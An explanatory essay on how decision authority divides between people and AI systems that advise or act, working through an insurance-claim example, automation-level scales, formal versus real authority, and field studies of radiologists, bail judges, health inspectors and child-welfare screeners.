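# Human decision authority when AI advises and when it acts

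## What it means to keep the decision when a machine advises

Decision authority is the right to decide what happens. A doctor has it over a prescription, a benefits officer over an application, and a chess player over the next move. Software now takes part in all these kinds of decisions, in different ways. A program may calculate a figure or recommend an action and leave the rest to a person. It may prepare an action and wait for someone to approve it. It may act unless someone stops it, or act with nobody watching. People often describe several of these arrangements by saying that a human "keeps the final decision" or stays "in the loop", but these phrases leave unclear what the human has to do and what happens if the human does nothing.

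Attempts to divide work between people and machines are older than modern AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published two lists, one of things people did better (improvising, reasoning inductively, exercising judgment) and one of things machines did better (reacting fast, applying force smoothly, reasoning deductively). *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, reprints the lists and calls them obviously out of date, since computers and sensors now outperform people in several of the categories. Specialists have not agreed on a replacement. Such lists also tend to assign a whole task to either the person or the machine, whereas many current arrangements split a single decision between them.

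### One insurance claim, five ways

Suppose a pipe floods a kitchen and ruins the floor. A new floor costs $5,000, the old one had lost a fifth of its value, and the owner pays the first $500 under the policy. If the policy covers the damage, the insurer owes $3,500. The policy covers a sudden burst but not a slow leak, so an adjuster, the employee who settles claims, has to determine which happened and then make sure the insurer pays the right amount.

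With a calculator, the adjuster reads the plumber's report, concludes that the pipe burst, types in the figures and gets $3,500. With a recommendation, a program analyzes the report, the photographs and the policy, then displays its finding that the pipe burst suddenly and its recommendation to pay $3,500. The adjuster can agree, choose another sum or refuse, and must enter any payment by hand. With an approval button, the program also fills in the payment order and the letter to the owner, and the adjuster sends both with one click. With a veto window, the program schedules the payment for noon the next day and notifies the adjuster, who can cancel it until then. With no person involved, the program pays or refuses within seconds. The owner can complain afterwards, and an employee may then reopen the file, but nobody is assigned to review the claim before any money is paid.

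| Version | Who sends the payment | If the adjuster does nothing | Time the adjuster has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Adjuster | No payment | Up to the insurer's own deadline |
| Recommendation | Adjuster | No payment | Up to the insurer's own deadline |
| Approval button | Program, after a click | No payment | Open, though other claims queue behind this one |
| Veto window | Program | Payment goes out | Until noon the next day |
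| No person | Program | Payment goes out | None |

The calculator and the recommendation are *advisory designs*, in which the machine calculates or recommends and a person decides and acts. The button is an *approval design*, in which the machine acts only after a person says yes. The veto window is a *monitoring design*, in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The last version is *full delegation*. Under any design, a person's departure from what the machine recommended or proposed is an *override*.

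When an adjuster must click a button to approve each claim, a week's illness holds up every claim. The same absence lets every claim through if claims are approved automatically unless the adjuster vetoes them within a set time. Neither default is safe in itself. Waiting for a click can leave a family without a floor in their home, and a veto window applied to refusals would turn families down because no one objected in time.

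Advice and approval both need a person's agreement, but they differ in how much effort agreeing takes compared with disagreeing. An adjuster working from a recommendation has to enter the payment whatever the sum, so paying $3,500 and paying $2,000 take about the same effort. Under the approval design, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means rejecting the order and preparing another. The program also has its own access to the payment system, so a fault in the approval step can let money out, which cannot happen with a program that only displays text. An advisory design can come to work like an approval design without anyone changing the rules. If the insurer starts filling in the payment form with the recommended sum, the adjuster still formally sends the payment, but in practice only has to press a button to agree.

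### Four stages and ten levels

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided any such task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the flooded kitchen case, gathering means collecting the plumber's report and the photographs. Analysis means working out that the pipe burst and that the loss comes to $3,500. Choosing means deciding to pay, and carrying out the action means sending the money. The calculator does a small part of the analysis. The recommending program does the gathering and most of the analysis, and contributes to the choice. The approval button adds the final stage, sending the money, but only after someone clicks it.

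When the decision is broken into stages, the advisory design seems to protect human control less than its name suggests. The adjuster still chooses, but from material the program has selected and interpreted, so control over the choice is only as valuable as access to those earlier stages. If the plumber wrote that the joint had been dripping for months and the program's summary omits that sentence, an adjuster who reads only the summary will wrongly choose to pay, despite having full authority over the decision.

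The best-known scale for grading automation is older and has a single dimension. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the report's ten-level scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The original table was three pages long. The version in common use is the condensed one that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which reads roughly as follows.

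| Level | What the computer does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one | Advisory |
| **Advice ends here** | **Action by the machine begins** | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Monitoring |
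| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Monitoring if the person can still reverse the action, otherwise full delegation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Full delegation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects to | Full delegation |
| 10 | Selects and acts without regard to the person | Full delegation |

Up to level 4, the computer only provides information, and nothing changes until a person acts on it. From level 5 up, the computer has the means to act. The original scale has no right-hand column or dividing line. Its steps are uneven, since levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in the form consent takes, and levels 7 to 10 mostly in what the person is told afterwards. A calculator has no clear place on the scale because it offers no options but gives more than "no help".

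Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a more basic objection and calls the scale "mind-limiting". A single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman proposes two axes, so that a designer can aim for both high automation and high human control. This is a strong objection to using the scale as a general theory of automation. A program that reads 300 pages of claim documents and marks the twelve sentences that matter automates a great deal, and it probably gives the adjuster better control over the outcome. But the order of the scale's levels works reasonably well for the narrower question of whether an action can happen without a person's consent.

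Researchers still use the scale to classify systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied its ten levels to software for exploring data through charts, where either the user or the program can take the next step. The review found only five of the levels in use. At the highest of these, the system acts by itself and then informs the user. One system had modules that operated at different levels, which is a reason to grade individual functions rather than whole products. The review advises choosing a level to fit the task, the users and the circumstances. The scale doesn't help with that choice, and according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, it was never intended to in the 1978 report.

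### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller measures the state of something, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again. A person steering by hand is part of that loop. Sheridan and Verplank worked on supervisory control, in which a machine with sensors and a computer runs the loop by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. An experimental mechanical arm at MIT in the late 1970s is an example. The operator taught the arm a sequence for unscrewing a nut: turn, pull, and if the nut resists the pull, turn again. Pressing one button then made the arm run the whole sequence and drop the nut in a box. The operator watched, and could stop the arm with another button or take control at once by pulling on the control stick.

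The terms in, on and out of the loop became prominent through the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, classified robotic weapons by the part a human plays. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both with no human input. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, in which it included out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapon with so little supervision that it is effectively unsupervised. The US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher accepted part of this reasoning, although he supported autonomous weapons. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, he wrote that oversight would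 not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

An official term can cover both monitoring and full delegation. A 2012 US directive used "autonomous weapon system" for weapons that fire without human input, but Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the term also covers weapons under human supervision. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher credit the 2012 report with starting a lively legal debate about taking humans out of the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

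The phrase "in the loop" has a third source, machine learning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses train the model. The user of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, has all three roles. The machine-learning sense can be set aside here because it has little to do with decision authority. In active learning, for example, a program picks the cases it is least sure of and asks people to label them. Their labels improve a future model but don't decide anything about the cases themselves.

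The term "human in the loop" has been ambiguous from the start. The weapons definition of 2012 covers both a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot may find the target and fire, and a machine that finds the target itself and waits for permission. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) finds the same ambiguity in civilian software. In one example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, a program warns that the patient has diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or keeps it because the pain is acute. In another, a fraud detection program flags transactions for people to confirm. Much of the literature calls both kinds of system "human in the loop". Natarajan and colleagues would keep that label for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people correct or confirm it, and call the physician's case "AI in the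 loop".

Natarajan and colleagues offer a practical test, which is to remove the AI and see whether the process still exists. A physician would still prescribe, but a video recommender would recommend nothing. The answer affects how to measure success, because a program's accuracy is a good measure of how well a recommender works but a poor measure of whether a physician's patients get better. The test is harder to apply to a single product, and they acknowledge that one type of process usually contains the other. For example, a machine can take over the well-defined job of checking whether two drugs interact, but not the diagnosis that the check is part of.

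Their proposed label has not replaced the old one, and their version of "in the loop" is broad, since it includes people who only give feedback to a system that decides. Naming the arrangements by what the person does is simpler. "Human in the loop" then means the approval design, "on the loop" the monitoring design and "out of the loop" full delegation. A person who decides on a machine's advice is in none of these positions, because the machine takes no action that the person could approve, stop or miss.

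### Formal and real authority

All of these terms describe rights and product settings that establish who may decide. This is *formal authority*, the decision authority assigned by a law, a contract, a rule or a piece of software. Having formal authority is separate from affecting the outcome, and the standard account of the difference comes from the economics of organisations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define *real authority* as effective control over decisions and argue that it depends on who has the information. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, for example, but top executives may influence the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

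Their model has a superior and a subordinate facing several possible projects that look alike from the outside. At least one would do serious damage, and doing nothing yields zero. By spending effort, the superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the best project for herself, worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, above zero and at most one, measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

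*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α·B* − (the cost of her effort).

The middle term covers cases where the superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. A superior who has learned nothing can refuse the proposal and get zero, pick a project blindly and risk the damaging one, or approve the proposal and expect *αB*, which is more than zero. Approving is her best choice, even if she is neither lazy nor too trusting. She keeps the formal right to overrule, but the subordinate determines what happens in a share (1 − *E*)·*e* of cases.

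In the model, checking is worth (1 − *αe*)·*B* to the superior, because being informed brings her *B* where she would otherwise expect *e·α·B*. If the adjuster supervises a program and a right decision is worth $100, checking gains $58 when the program is mediocre, producing a proposal 60% of the time and matching the insurer's interest in 70% of its proposals. It gains $14.50 when the program is good, with rates of 95% and 90%. If a proper check takes $20 worth of the adjuster's time, she should check the mediocre program and sign whatever the good one proposes, including the one proposal in ten that she would reject if she looked. A better program therefore gives her less reason to exercise the authority that the rules reserve for her. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans later modelled this incentive for AI specifically.

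Heavy workloads and urgency also make superiors more likely to approve proposals without checking them properly. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's proposals and, in Aghion and Tirole's words, "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". When a decision is urgent, the delay from investigating is likely to outweigh the benefit, so the superior investigates only briefly, or not at all if *α* is high enough. Outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it. The times in the insurance table therefore affect real authority as well as convenience.

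Aghion and Tirole also analyse an arrangement close to the monitoring design, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate needs no prior approval, but the superior can examine the result and reverse it at a cost. She therefore reverses it only when the stakes exceed that cost. If recovering a payment from a homeowner costs the insurer $300 in letters and staff time, an overpayment of $200 stands even if the adjuster spots it.

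Some parts of the theory fit software better than others. The subordinate in the model has private interests, such as a career or an easier project. A claims program has none, but it can still have a low *α*, for instance because its developer tuned it to close files quickly. For Aghion and Tirole, the main benefit of giving up control is that subordinates search harder when nobody can overrule them, but there is no obvious reason to expect this of a program. The argument for rubber-stamping fits better, because it requires only that the person knows less than the machine, that finding out more takes effort, and that the proposals are good on average.

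Aghion and Tirole note a limit to this result in a footnote. In their basic model, formal authority is entirely useless to an uninformed superior only because even the subordinate's self-serving proposals do her no harm. If some proposals would harm her, and the subordinate can show her evidence that she can verify without effort, she can refuse to sign until the evidence rules the harmful ones out. For example, an adjuster who has not studied the file can still insist on seeing the plumber's own sentence about the pipe. A confidence score or a fluent explanation that she cannot check does not help her do this.

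Real authority is also hard to observe, which is a problem for laws that depend on whether a person was genuinely involved in a decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the superior overrules subordinates as one measure. But they warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be overruled, and a developer can produce the same effect by training a program on the adjuster's past refusals. A superior may also let small things pass on purpose to save her interventions for important ones, which, unlike rubber-stamping, is a use of authority. An adjuster who approved all of last month's 400 proposals may have read every file and agreed, or may have read none. Finding out which requires cases where the program is known to have been wrong.

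## When a person's final say improves on the machine's advice

A person with the final say can correct a machine's mistakes, but can also replace good advice with a worse decision. Whether the final say improves decisions overall depends on how often each happens.

### The override condition

Suppose an auditor goes back over 10,000 of the adjuster's claims and works out the correct payment for each. The program recommended the right payment with probability *a*. The adjuster overrode right recommendations with probability *u* and wrong ones with probability *w*. Noticing that $3,500 is wrong doesn't guarantee finding the right sum, so let *c* be the probability that her replacement for a wrong recommendation was right. If overriding a right recommendation always leads to a wrong decision, the share of claims she settles correctly is

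*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*wc*.

The first term covers the right recommendations she left alone, and the other covers the wrong ones she repaired. Her final say improves accuracy if the total exceeds *a*, which is what the insurer would get by paying whatever the program recommends. That is the case only if

*wc*/*u* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The left side is how many times more likely the adjuster is to correct a wrong recommendation than to replace a right one with a wrong one. The right side is the number of right recommendations the program makes for each wrong one, which is 4 at 80% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

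Suppose a person overrides 5% of the machine's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, and 80% of her replacements for the wrong ones are right. She then corrects 32% of the wrong recommendations, and the ratio of that rate to the rate at which she overrides right ones is 0.32/0.05, or 6.4.

| Program's accuracy | Right recommendations she spoils, per 10,000 claims | Wrong ones she repairs | Final accuracy |
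|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 640 | 82.4% |
| 86.5% | about 432 | about 432 | 86.5% |
| 90% | 450 | 320 | 88.7% |
| 95% | 475 | 160 | 91.9% |

The adjuster is equally skilled in every row. She adds 2.4 points to the accuracy of the 80% program but takes 1.3 points from the 90% program, because a better program leaves her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. She stops improving the results once the program's accuracy reaches about 86.5%. To improve on a 95% program, she would have to spoil fewer than 1.7% of its right recommendations while still catching the same share of the wrong ones. With a 99% program the limit is about 0.3%, which is roughly the situation of a chess player who consults a modern engine.

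In a yes-or-no decision, the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one, so *c* equals 1 and the person helps if more than half of her overrides are right.

In practice, *u* and *w* change as the machine improves. People may learn to override a better machine less, which lowers *u*, but its remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which lowers *w*. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim does three times as much harm as wrongly paying one, the insurer should give three times as much weight to the wrongful refusals an adjuster prevents or causes. An adjuster who lowers overall accuracy could then still be worth having.

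### Relying too much and too little at once

Researchers usually call a person's reliance on a machine appropriate if the person accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. The adjuster with the 90% program, for example, gets 1,130 of the 10,000 claims wrong. In 600 of them she accepted a wrong recommendation, which counts as over-reliance, and in 450 she rejected a right one, which counts as under-reliance. In the other 80, she replaced one wrong sum with another. Over-reliance is her most common error, yet she would make fewer errors, 1,000, if she accepted every recommendation.

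Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by separating how often a person follows the machine from how well she picks the cases. In their framework, the person forms her own answer, then sees the machine's and chooses between the two. Her reliance level is the probability that she chooses the machine's answer when the two differ. They compare her score with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the scores that the person and the machine would each get alone. The benchmark is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. The gap between them is the most that combining the two answers could add.

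Her shortfall from the benchmark then consists of reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could reach while relying on the machine as often as she does. They measure both losses in score because it doesn't matter whose answer she takes when person and machine are equally good in a given case.

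In the insurance example, the adjuster overrides 850 of the 90%-accurate program's recommendations. If all 850 overrides had replaced wrong recommendations, and 80% of her replacements had still been right, her accuracy would have been 96.8% instead of 88.7%. No real adjuster could choose so well, and the benchmark of Guo and colleagues doesn't require it, because it is based only on the information available to her. But the size of the gap suggests that telling people to trust a machine more or less is of limited help, because it changes how often they override without helping them tell good advice from bad.

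### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, a difference in performance divided by the spread of the scores, so that accuracy rates could be compared with measures of error or quality. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever party was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is conventionally a small effect. They did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). AI advice usually helped the people who received it, but on the outcomes measured, letting the stronger party work alone would have been better still.

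The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the machine, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the machine alone did better, the combination did worse than the machine (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the second figure mostly measures how much the person's final say reduced performance.

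One experiment in the review used two tasks on which the machine was right 73% of the time, so that only the people's skill differed. Participants classified images of birds or judged whether hotel reviews were fake. By the override condition, to improve on the machine they had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. People were right about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, so they must have repaired at least 17 of every 27 machine errors. On hotel reviews they scored 55% alone, barely above chance, and 69% with advice, four points below the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the condition well, since skill at the task should raise *w* and *c* and lower *u*.

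The type of task also mattered. The average *g* was −0.27 for decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creating something, such as a text or an image. The second average comes from only 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. Creative tasks may have done better because they contain routine parts that a machine can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each produced a complete answer to the same question. The three experiments that assigned them different parts of the task in advance had positive results on average, but were too few to be conclusive. Researchers had studied the effect of showing the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer much more, but neither made a significant difference.

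These results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The sample also excludes tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, and laboratory tasks may differ from those organisations give to software. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of all three arrangements.

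The models in these experiments are also old. If the split still holds, progress since 2023 has probably made a person's final say less valuable in decision tasks, because machines alone now outperform people alone on more of them.

### Radiologists with an AI second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, rather than the students or online workers often used in laboratory experiments, to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists read some images with no further information, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

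The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. It also rose for radiologists who were uncertain and fell for those who were already confident, often correctly, that nothing was wrong.

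Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues find two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, an error called *automation neglect*, which by itself would only reduce the benefit. They also did more damage by treating the estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

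In a hypothetical case, a patient has a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 50%, which adds no new information, so the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80%. One who gives it half weight multiplies them by two and gets 67%, which is still too high. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring concluded that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't already have, can sometimes make the two a better team.

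Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide up cases, given how radiologists behave and what their time costs. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. Few should go to a radiologist with AI advice, the arrangement regulators and hospitals generally favour. Many more should be handled this way if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own information.

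The experiment is limited evidence about current systems because its algorithm dates from 2019, even though the paper's latest version dates from August 2026. Reading past cases for a study may also differ from treating patients, although the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same images.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the everyday work of 389 radiologists at a large US health system as it introduced a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans. When the program finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Radiologists agreed with the program on 97% of the scans it cleared but only 84% of the scans it flagged.

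It makes sense to treat alerts and all-clears differently, because *a* can be very different for each. Pooled studies of such programs suggest that they detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. Suppose one scan in ten shows a clot. Out of 1,000 scans, the program then gives 786 all-clears, of which 774 are right, and 214 alerts, of which only 88 are right. Overriding all-clears raises accuracy only if the radiologist is more than 64 times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one. With alerts, even rejecting some at random would raise accuracy. But accuracy counts all errors equally, and missing a clot is usually much worse than a false alarm. More than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated.

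Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's alerts in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, so that *u* fell, or they may have stopped checking carefully, so that *w* fell as well. The second explanation would be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as the case requires. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same while each radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled, which is reassuring, but death rates are too coarse a measure to settle the question.

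Follow-up scans don't show whether the radiologist or the program was right either. Only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the program's advice, the radiologist and the program both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. This could mean that the original diagnosis was wrong or that the treatment had worked.

Radiologists with equal override rates also differed widely in how often they inspected alerts by moving their cursor over them. Those who inspected 8% of alerts and those who inspected 45% both agreed with 81% of the program's positive findings, while those who inspected about a quarter agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of disagreement, with the 8% group bypassing the program and the 45% group actively checking it.

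Both studies concern programs that classify images, so their results may not carry over to physicians who consult language models. A model that explains its reasoning gives a physician more to check, which could raise *w*, but a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis could lower it.

### Judges and health inspectors

Judges who set bail decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

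These overrides are hard to evaluate because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the conduct of those defendants indicates how all defendants below that score would behave if released. By extrapolating from such judges, they estimated how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm made the decisions. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look unskilled just for being lenient.

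On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The better and the worse judges overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court that only counted overrides could not have told them apart. This is a serious problem for Aghion and Tirole's suggestion to measure real authority by counting overrides, because the count may show that judges affect outcomes without showing whether they improve them.

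The difference seems to come from how judges use information that the algorithm lacks. Some of this information is in the report, such as a description of the charges or a note that the defendant is homeless. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

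The comparison assumes that judges should aim only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city does restrict them to that aim, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Where judges have several legitimate aims, the same method could wrongly classify a judge with different priorities as a bad predictor. A judge may also have private reasons to follow advice. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This may be because the recommendation protects the judge from blame if the decision turns out badly.

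Health inspectors are a useful comparison because they do have several aims. In early 2016, the inspections department of a large US city tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and the other added data from the review site Yelp and used a more complex model. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their area, then received a list that mixed their top choices with the algorithms' in random order. The department told inspectors that data had informed the additions, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

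In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a 2022 draft of the study, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues report that the restaurants the algorithms chose had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves, so they lost much of the benefit.

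Inspectors may have had good reasons to override the recommendations, such as saving travel time or visiting a restaurant that was more overdue. Glaeser and colleagues tested these possibilities and found little evidence that the overrides achieved either aim, or did better at targeting more serious violations or more popular restaurants. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly with other aims in mind, but did not substantially improve on those aims overall. All 55 departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed left inspectors considerable authority over whom to inspect.

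The size of the algorithms' advantage is less certain than these results suggest. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how many violations the others had. But Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that which restaurants were visited explains the whole advantage.

### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

Tests of human judgment rarely include cases in which the program is known to have been wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided some. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of welfare, criminal justice and health services. If the score for removal from the home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.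 The county later discovered that some of the database queries behind the scores had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen scores that were too high or too low.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The program had clearly changed workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. A follow-up with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) confirmed that workers overrode most of the faulty recommendations. They were good at noticing when the score was too low, but showed a slight automation bias when it was high enough that overriding it required approval. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were also much smaller in their decisions than if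 the county had followed the algorithm alone.

This is the most encouraging of the field studies, but it establishes less than its title implies. It shows that *w* was higher than *u*, meaning workers were more likely to reject a faulty score than a sound one. The override condition is stricter. If a program is right nine times in ten, *wc* has to be nine times as high as *u*. "Wrong" also has a narrow meaning here. A faulty score is one that differs from what the program should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

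Workers could also catch this kind of fault. They had the caller's account and access to the same administrative records as the program, so they could see earlier reports that the program had counted as zero. An error in how the model weighed its data, rather than in the data itself, would have been harder for them to catch.

### Information the machine lacks, and learning its weaknesses

People who defend the human final say often reply to results like these that a person knows things the machine doesn't, and the evidence supports that premise. In the X-ray experiment, clinical history, which the AI didn't have, made radiologists more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would beat 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with other X-ray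 data. On average, radiologists didn't consistently beat eight leading algorithms, but on a large subset of patients they beat all eight at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

But people don't always use the information they have well. The radiologists with clinical history gained nothing on average from the AI's advice. Most of the bail judges chose worse than the algorithm, even though they had relevant facts that it did not use. Giving a person the final say brings in their errors along with their knowledge, so it may be better to collect the knowledge separately. A hospital could ask radiologists for their opinion before they see the AI's and then combine the two with a formula. It could also send them the types of case where they are known to do better, as the atelectasis result suggests.

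The argument is weakest when the same cases are hard for both person and machine. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even when they hadn't seen its prediction. Part of what looks like misplaced trust in bad advice may therefore be due to the difficulty of the case. This overlap also means that a person's general accuracy overstates *c*, because the wrong advice she has to replace falls disproportionately on the cases where she is least reliable.

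Another reply is that people learn a machine's weaknesses with practice, but most experiments end before they can. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases and never told them which answers were right. Only ten included a condition with such feedback. In those conditions, people and machines together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and in the rest they did slightly worse (−0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

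The contrast was larger in studies that also explained the machine's answers. The average was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Explanations may help only if people can find out when one is misleading. These comparisons are between different studies, however, none of which varied only feedback. The positive estimate is also based on just 24 effects.

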